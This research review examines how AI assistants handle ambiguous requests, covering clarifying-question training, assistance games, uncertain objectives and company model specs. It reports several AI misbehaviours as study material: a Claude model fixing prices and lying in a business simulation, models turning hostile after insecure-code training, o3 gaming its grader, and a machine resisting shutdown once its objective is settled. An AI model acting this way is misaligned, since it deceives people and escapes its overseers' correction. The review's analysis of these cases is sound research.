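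### Habit or uncertainty

A model rewarded for asking questions may learn only to ask more often. In that case, its rate of asking should rise by similar amounts on clear and ambiguous requests. Wu and colleagues took a CollabLLM model trained only on coding and tested it on a different task, answering questions about a passage of text. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The model asked more often in both cases, but the increase in percentage points was about twice as large for ambiguous questions.

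Sensitivity to the penalty for asking a question is harder to explain as a habit. When the stated penalty rose from 0 to 2 to 20, the self-play assistant asked in 54.8%, 42.7% and 18.3% of conversations about general-knowledge questions. At penalties not used in training, its rates fell in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the same penalties in its prompt but not the training, asked more as the penalty rose, from 23.6% to 49.6%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less as the penalty rose, but its rate changed less than the self-play assistant's.

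When the penalty for asking a question rises, the rule requires the assistant to ask less often overall and to drop only the questions that are no longer worth asking. Berant and colleagues checked which requests the assistant stopped asking about when the penalty rose from 0 to 20. On a scale where 1 means it stopped asking about exactly the right ones, it scored 0.47 on general knowledge and 0.60 on financial reports. It has learned something about which questions are worth asking, but far from everything. It also reads the penalty as a number in its prompt, while an assistant in ordinary use would have to work out from the situation how much a question would bother someone.

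Other results are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of their model that could choose between asking and answering. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same overall rate. It was better at recognizing clear questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%). This is useful for a model to track, but it has more to do with the model's own knowledge than with what the user meant.

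Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk on two unfamiliar sets of trivia and search questions, where it asked for clarification only 5.6% and 9.4% of the time. They regard this as healthy restraint, but the model may have missed most of the ambiguity it was supposed to notice. The second set is the source of the questions in AmbigQA, the ambiguity benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, and AmbigQA's annotators judged about 56% of the questions ambiguous. CLEAT's agent also did better than its rivals in two environments it had not trained on, but one is a game of twenty questions and the other gives credit for drawing out unstated details. Because both environments reward asking, these results show little about whether the agent refrains when it should.

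None of these rewards accounts for the damage a wrong action could do, so they don't train an assistant to respond to stakes more strongly than the coding agents did. The self-play formula could include this damage by subtracting more for more damaging mistakes. A test like the one with stated prices could then show whether the assistant had learned to respond to stakes.

### Too many questions

People may reject clarifying questions because many of them are a nuisance. If so, training assistants to ask more would make them worse. Simple attempts to encourage questions support this worry. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions and to clarify where necessary, the share of its emotional support messages with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. It also began to ask for clarification, but at points that matched people's choices slightly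 less often than chance. One participant in the CollabLLM study complained that an assistant prompted to be proactive "asked me the same questions over and over", and another that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

Training can reduce needless questions by penalizing questions. The self-play reward does so explicitly, CollabLLM penalizes long conversations, and Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the direct answer. In the CollabLLM study, 201 people each wrote a document with the original model, an assistant prompted to be proactive, or the trained model. Those who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original and 15.6% less than those who used the proactive assistant. Their satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the original. The frequency of needless questions depends on the model as well as the reward. When Li and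 colleagues applied the CIGAsk recipe to Gemma 2 9B, it asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

The time saved is the strongest evidence against the objection because it was measured with real people. But the study required at least eight turns of conversation, so nobody could leave after a quick answer. People who have agreed to a long exchange probably mind questions less than someone who wants a single fact.

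### Learning from simulated users

All of these methods use a language model to simulate the user, at least in training. Simulated users have precisely defined goals, answer every question and rarely show impatience. An assistant could learn to depend on this and do badly with people who are vague or discover what they want only as they go along.

The quality of the simulated user affects whether the assistant learns to ask. When a 3-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-4o as the user in CIGAsk's training, the share of ambiguous requests on which the assistant asked fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. In a check of eight cases, the smaller model's reply matched its assigned intention only once. In one case, when asked which expense it meant, it named research and development, though its instructions specified selling and administration. A question that gets a false answer earns little credit, so the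 assistant learned that asking was seldom worthwhile. With a 7-billion-parameter user, which answered correctly in all eight cases, the results were close to those with GPT-4o.

Researchers have taken some precautions when using simulated users. Li and colleagues told theirs never to reveal the answer and to push back on vague questions. Zhang and colleagues used different simulators for training and testing, so that their model could not succeed by exploiting the first one's quirks. Berant and colleagues replaced their simulated user with a smaller model and got similar results. These steps guard against an assistant that has adapted to one simulator, but all the simulators cooperate with the assistant.

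The CollabLLM study shows that training on simulated conversations can carry over to real ones. It measured satisfaction, time and participants' ratings of their own documents, in tasks with no hidden correct answer, so it cannot show whether the assistant understood what each person wanted. Huang and colleagues name real users and changing goals as open problems for CLEAT. Their method would also be hard to use with real people because it replays the same moment of a conversation several times with the same goal, and a real person can go through that moment only once.

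## Assistants built to reason about what the user wants

Training can teach a model when to ask for clarification, but the finished model contains no explicit list of things the user might mean. Two recent systems do represent these possibilities explicitly and revise their probabilities as they work. AssistanceZero plays an assistance game, in which both players share a reward that only the human knows at the start. REVOIR adds the same idea to existing language models. Because their designers built in uncertainty about the objective, these systems are a useful standard for judging ordinary assistants.

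### A building assistant that predicts the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues set their game in a simplified version of Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. A human and an assistant share an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose one for each mistake. They cannot talk, so the assistant has to infer the house from what the human does. It needs little information to help dig a foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

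Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but contributed nothing when the blueprint was hidden. They attribute this to the noisy reward. The shared score also depends on the human's moves, which the assistant barely controls, and even a sensible guess about where a wall will go sometimes loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing.

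AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing a move. Its network takes in the history of play and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house;
- a prediction of the human's next move;
- an estimate of the reward still to come;
- a first guess at good moves for the assistant.

The first output is an explicit belief about what the human wants. This belief is specified position by position, so it can cover more than $10^{400}$ possible houses without listing them.

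During training, the system chooses moves with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess:

1. The search picks a promising move for the assistant and samples a human move from the network's prediction.
2. It scores the two moves by averaging their reward over the houses the network considers possible. If a block has a 70% chance of being right, placing it is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$ points.
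3. It continues from the resulting position until it reaches one it has not examined, where the network's estimate stands in for the rest of the game.
4. It adds up the rewards and credits them to the moves that led there. After many repetitions, it favours the moves it has tried most often.

A block that is less than 50% likely to be right loses points on average, according to the calculation in step 2. The assistant therefore usually does better to wait and watch, which is the closest it can come to asking a clarifying question.

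The table shows results with a simulated human on houses that were not used in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

When the researchers switched off the search after training, the human still needed 158 actions and the assistant still built 27.3%. The network had learned to choose good moves without a separate step that used its predictions. But a version trained without memory of earlier moves contributed about zero. A policy can therefore depend on evidence about someone's goal without using an explicit belief when it acts.

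Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants using methods similar to the first stages of training a chat assistant. One learned to predict what humans would build, and another then learned to imitate an expert human helper. With a more realistic simulated human, these assistants built 2–3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero. The researchers did not test preference training, partly because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge in isolation. Clarifying questions are similarly hard for raters to judge.

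Sixteen people then each built one house several times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero removed similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones. But everyone had a complete blueprint, so the study did not test whether the assistant could help people who were still deciding what they wanted.

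The paper ends with a proposal for language models in which chat messages would be the moves and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the conversation completed the task. In a coding version, the goal would be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would gain by finding bugs the user had missed. Laidlaw and colleagues expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions, especially about tasks too complex to describe in a message or two. CollabLLM's training on simulated conversations is already close to this, but it lacks the separate goal prediction that helped so much in Minecraft.

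### Adding a belief to an existing language model

Nobody can list everything a person might mean by a sentence, and existing methods for solving assistance games do not work on open-ended conversation. REVOIR, by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a language model to approximate each part of the calculation and needs no further training. Given a question such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", it follows these steps:

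1. The model proposes up to five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake.
2. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR converts the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. It writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the answer of a user with each intent, updates the weights and estimates how good its final reply would then be.
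4. REVOIR subtracts a cost for messages that are longer than the user wants to read or write.
5. It asks the best question if that is worth more than replying at once, and otherwise replies.

The researchers used the weights in place of Bayes' rule. They avoided using the language model's probabilities for pieces of text because typos and length can change those probabilities without changing the meaning. Dong and colleagues make a similar calculation manageable by limiting the assistant to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, whereas REVOIR can ask any question.

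As in the database example, an assistant has less reason to ask when the user can easily correct a mistake. REVOIR accounts for this by counting what the assistant would learn from a correction as part of the value of replying.

In tests on ambiguous trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions when the user could correct its reply. At one cost setting, it asked 2.4 per conversation, down from 5.2 when its reply was final. The same model, prompted to think and then either ask or answer, asked more when corrections were possible, going from 3.8 questions to 4.5. The paper also says that REVOIR needs fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections are possible, which was true at most settings, but at the strictest one the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

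On this small model, REVOIR's replies were not clearly better than those of the prompted model. At the strictest setting with a final reply, it scored 0.537 out of 1 against 0.541, but asked about half as many questions. The gains were larger on ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an assistant based on Llama 3.1 70B makes breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. These results are for users whose preferences the assistant had not seen before:

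| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompted to think, then ask or act | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, complete sets of preferences | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

In the paper's main comparison, REVOIR scored 56–59% and the fine-tuned assistant scored 44%, with REVOIR asking a fifth as many questions. The 56% figure is fairer, because the 59% comes from users whose own preferences were among the examples in REVOIR's prompt. In the 56% case, REVOIR still had examples of other users' preferences to draw on. Without them, it did about as well as an assistant that always asks, while asking a tenth as many questions.

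An explicit belief about the user's preferences was not enough on its own. One version of REVOIR weighed six complete sets of preferences against each other, and without examples it did no better than ordinary prompting. Six sets are unlikely to include the right combination. The better version gave each preference its own probability, so it could be right about the milk even when it was wrong about the drinks.

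Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether ordinary reasoning could replace this calculation. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on the trivia questions at five levels of reasoning effort, with a prompt that let it either ask a clarifying question or answer. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its replies improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help. GPT-5.4-mini's replies still scored below REVOIR's, which suggests that it wasn't asking less because it had worked out what the user meant.

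With some reasoning and no opportunity to ask questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher than any of the methods that could ask, apparently because it covered several readings in one reply. For the Santa question, it listed actors from several versions of the film. The scoring did not penalize long answers. An assistant can cover several readings when the alternatives are short, but before deleting a database it has to know which one the user means.

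### A fixed criterion with an uncertain part

AssistanceZero and REVOIR both maximize a quantity whose definition does not change while they work. In Minecraft, it is correct moves minus incorrect ones. In REVOIR, it is how well the result fits the user's intent, minus the cost of the messages. But each depends on something unknown, the house or the intent. Leaving aside later moves, the choice is

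$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R(s,a;\theta).$$

The designers fix $R$ before the user arrives, while the belief $b$ changes with every block or message. One system can therefore have a fixed criterion $R$ and be uncertain about the parameters $\theta$, which represent what this user wants. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* similarly describes the change to the code as replacing a known reward function with a distribution over reward functions.

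An assistant that is uncertain about $\theta$ can still have a harmful incentive if $R$ is wrong. While trying to improve PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. The assistant was still uncertain about the house, but they warn that this reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead. Learning more about the blueprint would not remove that incentive.

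Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that is supposed to serve human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and could ask good questions about it, but no answer would make it give up the paperclips.

The essay explains an objection to Russell's approach from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research organization. A machine has reason to defer to people while they can still teach it something about its objective. Once it has learned everything it can, it will act on its conclusion. If the right objective isn't among those it considers possible, that conclusion will be wrong, and the machine will have no further reason to let anyone stop it. The objection is much weaker if the right objective is among the possibilities and the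 evidence can identify it, so the disagreement is largely about whether designers can ensure both for a very capable machine.

### Where beliefs about users go wrong

A system that infers what someone wants needs a model of how that person behaves. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further away. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she prefers the nearby reward or likes it almost as much as the other. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the robot's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did.

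People may also be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies an assistant that helps someone choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs the person is still discovering. When the assistant treated early choices as coming from someone who already knew the best option, its help was worse than no help in almost every case. An assistant that accounted for the person's learning but modeled it wrongly usually did better, but could still fail to help.

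It is less clear how accurate the model of the human needs to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in this model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, though they construct such cases deliberately. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error, so better models of people should lead to better inferences.

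Laidlaw and colleagues found that how well an assistant performed in Minecraft depended on the simulated human it was trained with. They compared eight simulated humans with recordings of five people. The simulated humans trained to choose near-optimal moves built faster than the real people and predicted their moves badly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst. The best assistants were trained with simulated humans that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

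REVOIR performed well even when its model of the user was wrong in one respect. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user brush off a fifth of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's user model did not account for. Its final replies were still the most accurate, and the accuracy of the prompted models fell as brush-offs became more common. But a brush-off only withholds information. A user who misunderstands the question and confidently gives a wrong answer could do more harm, as the careless simulated user did in CIGAsk's training.

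The right intent may also be missing from REVOIR's five candidates. Suppose both candidates for "delete the old database" involve deleting a whole database, but the programmer only wants to delete old records from the current one. REVOIR only simulates users who hold one of its candidate intents, so no simulated user objects to deleting a whole database. Asking whether she wants that will therefore look worthless, even though it is the most important question. REVOIR proposes new candidates as the conversation continues, so it can recover if something the user writes points to the missing one.

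Another weakness is that REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Suppose a booking needs the right city and the right date, each has two equally likely possibilities, and each question subtracts 0.3 from the payoff. A fully correct booking is worth 1 and any other is worth nothing. Booking at once is worth 0.25, and asking one question before booking is worth $0.5-0.3=0.2$, so REVOIR would book at once, even though asking both questions would be worth $1-0.6=0.4$. In the kitchen, it also had to ask all its questions before it started work, so it could not make the crust while waiting for an answer, as the pie-making robot did. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of assistance games where a single well-chosen human move reveals the goal, which makes the full game tractable, but an ordinary request need not reveal the goal this way.

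REVOIR's reliance on corrections would work less well with real people, because an assistant that answers first and waits for a correction needs a user who notices its mistakes. Human readers agreed with the simulated user about whether a reply was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections. Of the ten rejected replies that the readers accepted, six looked fine but conflicted with what the user had meant.

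REVOIR also relies on one language model to propose the intents, simulate the answers and judge the results, so a blind spot in that model can affect all three steps. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a test that could check REVOIR's estimates independently. The tasks are optimization problems with some facts missing, and a solver calculates exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. Researchers can then distinguish an agent that asks about the wrong things from one that gets the right facts but plans badly.

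### Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers avoid inferring what a person wants and try to give the person more control instead. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to maximize the human's *effective empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens later. At each moment, it is the mutual information

$$I(a^H;s^+\mid s)$$

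between her action $a^H$ and a future state $s^+$, given the current state $s$. Suppose she tries one of two doors with equal probability. If both are blocked, her choice changes nothing and the value is zero. If the assistant clears them and they lead to different rooms, the value is one bit. The assistant has helped without knowing which room she prefers.

The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward people obtain. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that people's wishes are spread evenly over all states, though real wishes are not. In one kitchen of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the method scored 91 with a simulated partner. An assistant that inferred the partner's reward scored 39, worse than the 69 scored by one that moved at random. The method's advantage was smaller in the other two kitchens.

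*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Coding assistants often write a long block of code that contains one wrong assumption, which the user has to find and fix. The researchers trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To find that point in existing programs, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was, and kept the longest one whose total probability stayed above a threshold. They needed no ratings or other feedback from people.

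In a study of 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. The participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. Most research on clarifying questions uses simulated users instead of real people. However, like confidence thresholds for asking, this assistant's threshold doesn't account for the stakes, such as whether a very predictable line of code would delete the wrong database.

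Ellis and colleagues use empowerment in place of the human's reward function in an assistance game. Their assistant has a fixed objective and keeps no belief about what a particular user wants, yet it leaves important decisions to that user. So an assistant can stop at the right moment without being uncertain about its objective in Russell's sense.

People do not always want control over the future, though. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that only maximized their options would have reason to discourage them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can also increase its user's control at the expense of a bystander, particularly when it controls a bottleneck that both of them depend on.

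## Whether the choice between fixed and uncertain objectives fits language-model agents

AssistanceZero and REVOIR each maximize a written formula, so anyone can check which part is fixed and which part the system has to learn. Nobody has written such a formula for an ordinary coding agent. Researchers disagree about whether these agents have goals of their own, play a character who has goals, or just do what their training rewarded. Russell's two designs, fixed and uncertain objectives, fit some of these accounts better than others.

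To compare fixed and uncertain objectives, suppose a developer, Maya, tells a coding agent to "clean up the repository", which holds a project's code and its history. The repository contains temporary files that the software can recreate, a folder of old experiments, and a dozen branches (separate lines of work on the code) whose changes are already in the main version. Another branch holds the only copy of unfinished work by her colleague Tom, who last worked on it four months ago.

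An agent with the fixed objective of removing everything the main version doesn't need would delete Tom's branch too. An agent playing an assistance game would delete the temporary files without asking, because almost any reading of the request covers them, but would ask about the branch.

### Goals learned by imitation

Russell said in 2024 that language models do not optimize a fixed objective, but he meant this as a criticism and thought the problem had "gotten worse". Developers train these models to imitate people, and people act on goals. By Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, a model that imitates goal-driven behaviour well will probably contain something like the goals that produced it. Russell expects the model to pursue those goals for itself instead of helping people achieve them. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, which is a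 normal goal for a person but a deviant one for a machine.

If he is right, language models fit neither of his designs, because they have goals that nobody specified and that do not depend on what the user wants.

His argument gives good reason to expect a model trained on human text to represent human goals, but much weaker reason to expect it to adopt any of them as its own. To predict text by millions of people with conflicting aims, a model needs some representation of what each writer wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent David's ambition, but it does not have to want the job.

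Some evidence also suggests that models do not simply take over human goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people choose goals for themselves, and found that they choose differently. However, a laboratory learning task is very different from a proposal of marriage, and a model could copy some human goals and not others. Russell's account also leaves out the later stages of training, which could weaken or strengthen a goal picked up from text.

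The human text an agent was trained on may shape how it pursues a goal, even when the goal comes from its instructions. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, much as an unscrupulous businessperson might.

In Maya's repository, the human goal to look for is a programmer's liking for tidy code. An agent that had adopted it might rename files and rewrite clumsy functions that she never mentioned. This would be weak evidence, because the agent could have read "clean up" too broadly. The evidence would be stronger if the agent kept tidying after Maya said she only cared about the branches. Models in the essay-writing experiment worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked highly, which makes such persistence seem less likely, but the experiment did not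 test this directly.

### What training can guarantee

Rohin Shah, who compared assistance with reward learning, thinks assistance games describe well how an assistant should behave. He sees no conflict between assistance games and deep learning, because deep learning answers a separate question: how to get a system to behave that way. Laidlaw and colleagues have since used deep learning to solve an assistance game with a vast number of goals.

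Shah doubts that assistance games suit large, general models. Training searches through an enormous range of possible programs, each a different setting of the network's weights, for one that scores well. The intelligent part is the program it finds, and the search is comparatively simple. To have the safety properties Russell wants, the program itself must keep several possibilities open about what people want and narrow them down by observing people. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason like a player in an assistance game. Shah would be keener on the approach if capable AI were coming from explicit planning, where a designer could build the uncertainty into the planner.

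For example, an agent that has practised on repositories may ask before deleting Tom's branch either because it has weighed the risk or because it follows a rule about branches with unmerged changes. If Maya then tells it to clean up her cloud storage, which has no branches, the agent has a reason to ask only if it weighs the risk.

Shah's argument also applies to every other claim about what a trained model is pursuing. Training does not guarantee a program that is uncertain about Maya's wishes, and it also does not guarantee one that maximizes the reward or has adopted human goals. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the training method which side of Russell's division a model falls on, and have to examine the trained model.

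They can still make some programs more likely than others. If the practice tasks also included cloud storage, email and databases, the rule about branches would fail on most of them. Gemma learned to estimate users' flight preferences when trained on guesses from a Bayesian calculation, but nobody has such a calculation for a request like Maya's.

Shah also defends Russell's programme against the criticism that deep learning has made it irrelevant. Russell wanted the field to stop writing reward functions by hand, and Shah considers preference training a dramatic move in that direction. He points out that much of the early work on this training took place at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. He thinks today's chatbots look a lot like the assistants the theory recommends, although he doubts that research on assistance games did much to cause the resemblance.

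This is a fair point about how the objective is written. But Russell also demands that the machine keep learning what people want while it works, and preference training alone does not meet that demand. Training on tasks that a program can check has also brought back hand-written rewards.

### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a language model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches the network to portray many real people and fictional characters, and later training refines one of these, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier work, including Shanahan and colleagues (2023). They think it can be misleading to attribute beliefs or goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with fictional characters.

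If they are right, asking whether "the model" has a fixed or an uncertain objective conflates the Assistant with the network. The Assistant may resemble a good professional, who wants to help and knows that she has to find out what her client needs. The network, however, is uncertain about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply to that request. For instance, models trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states. On their account, the training had raised the probability the network assigned to the Assistant living in the nineteenth century.

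Either of these uncertainties can exist without the other. A network could be very unsure what kind of person the Assistant is and still portray someone who is certain that Maya wants Tom's branch deleted. It could also be confident that the Assistant is a careful engineer who always checks. Only the character's uncertainty corresponds to the belief in an assistance game, because that belief is about what the user wants.

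The best evidence for the character view is that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests start to express a wish to harm people, even though the training data contain nothing about that. The effect disappears when the users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is much the same in both cases, but someone who slips it in unasked is probably malicious rather than obliging. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature that strongly influences this kind of misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text.

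Other work suggests that the character can change during a conversation. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before assistant training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant end of this direction, and the model then behaves less like an assistant. An agent's objective might then depend on how the conversation has gone as well as on what the user wants.

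Marks and colleagues do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and plays the character only because doing so serves them. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. They warn that evidence from inside the network may make their view look better supported than it is, because researchers may find representations carried over from pretraining easier to interpret than those created by later training.

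Another problem is that the view can explain almost anything after the fact. Reinforcement learning made a version of o3 follow the grader's wishes, but a defender could reply that the training had turned the Assistant into someone who works for the grader. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their model. When one Claude model answered "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" by calling the sum incorrect and then, in the next line, correct, they attributed this to an author working from contradictory notes about a character. That may be true, but the same explanation seems able to cover almost any mistake.

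### Norms for a role

An assistance game assumes that there is a $\theta$ to discover, a complete account of what Maya wants that settles every trade-off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) doubts that people have one. It argues that people cannot always weigh their values on a single scale, and that preferences change, depend on context and often do not exist until someone has a reason to form them. Maya may have no opinion about the old experiments until she sees a list of them. A question from the agent would then lead her to form a preference rather than reveal one she already had.

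They group inverse reinforcement learning (including the cooperative version behind assistance games), RLHF and DPO together because all of them represent what people want with a reward or utility function. On this view, Russell's dispute with the standard model is about who knows the function, and both sides accept that there is one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather developers align each system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be an ideal of what a good assistant does. They would reserve reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to make trade-offs among their values. They also deny that a rational agent has to maximize expected utility, and suggest tools whose preferences are coherent only within a limited setting. Such a tool would have no overall objective,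 so asking whether its objective was fixed or uncertain would make little sense.

The advantage of their approach is clearest with Tom. In an assistance game between Maya and the agent, Tom's unfinished work matters only as much as Maya cares about it. Russell's first principle is about human preferences in general, so Russell could add Tom to the game, but the machine would then need a way to weigh Tom's wishes against Maya's. Engineers already follow the standard of leaving a colleague's unfinished work alone until he agrees, which gives the agent an answer with much less calculation.

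But the standard doesn't determine whether the experiments are clutter. A good assistant would find out what Maya thinks about them, which requires something like a belief about her wishes, even if she is still forming them. People can also disagree about what the role requires. A start-up might expect its agents to delete anything untouched for three months, while a bank might forbid it. Norms seem better suited to limiting what an agent may do than to identifying what a particular user wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are also recommending a target for developers, and an agent trained towards it could still have learned something else.

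### What the companies write down

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. This differs from both of Russell's designs because the guidance is in ordinary language and covers what to aim at and when to defer.

The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows the assistant to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it, and forbids it from seeking revenue for OpenAI, its own preservation or extra resources. The people who use the model supply most of the content of these goals when they instruct it. OpenAI's own rules take priority, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally defaults that context can override.

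OpenAI treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants. The assistant should consider "the underlying intent and context" as well as the wording, and allow for the possibility that a user left out a "not". If the intent is unclear, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. Agents should lean towards caution and keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low. This guidance is close to the value-of-information rule, but without numerical calculations. OpenAI also tells the assistant to start by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it can avoid trivial questions.

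Two of OpenAI's examples resemble Maya's request. In one, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, which OpenAI classes as pursuing the wrong objective. In the other, a user wants help with an overfull inbox and explicitly asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive them instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. An agent that followed this example would show Maya what it proposed to remove and save a copy of Tom's branch first. With a copy, a mistake does much less harm, so the agent has less need to ask.

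OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. So an agent might use a user's remarks from last month to interpret today's request. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy, but he regrets that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects.

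The revised document differs most from Russell's theory in its reasons for deferring to people. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a model predicts that a user will regret sending an angry email, it can say so, but it should not act as though the user had already decided not to send it.

In an assistance game, an agent can act on a good enough prediction of a person's decision instead of asking for it. Suppose that deleting Tom's branch gains 10 if Maya wants it gone and loses 500 if she doesn't, and that asking her loses 4. If $p$ is the probability that she wants it gone, the expected loss from deleting it without asking is $(1-p)\times500$. If the agent is 70% sure, that loss is 150, which is more than 4, so it should ask. If it has read enough of her messages to be 99.9% sure, the loss is 0.5 and it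 should delete the branch. Under OpenAI's guidance, even a 99.9% certain prediction of Maya's decision does not count as her decision.

OpenAI bases part of the model's deference on people's right to decide, so that part remains even after the model has learned all it can. The revised Model Spec also requires models to remain correctable and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

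A supporter of Russell's design could answer that such a rule is only as reliable as the training behind it. In the off-switch game, the machine waits because waiting serves its own objective. A model that had learned some other objective would have a reason to look for ways around a rule about deference, as the models that found arguments for not following a constitution did when training rewarded this. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". But uncertainty about the objective would also have to come from training, and Shah's argument applies to it equally.

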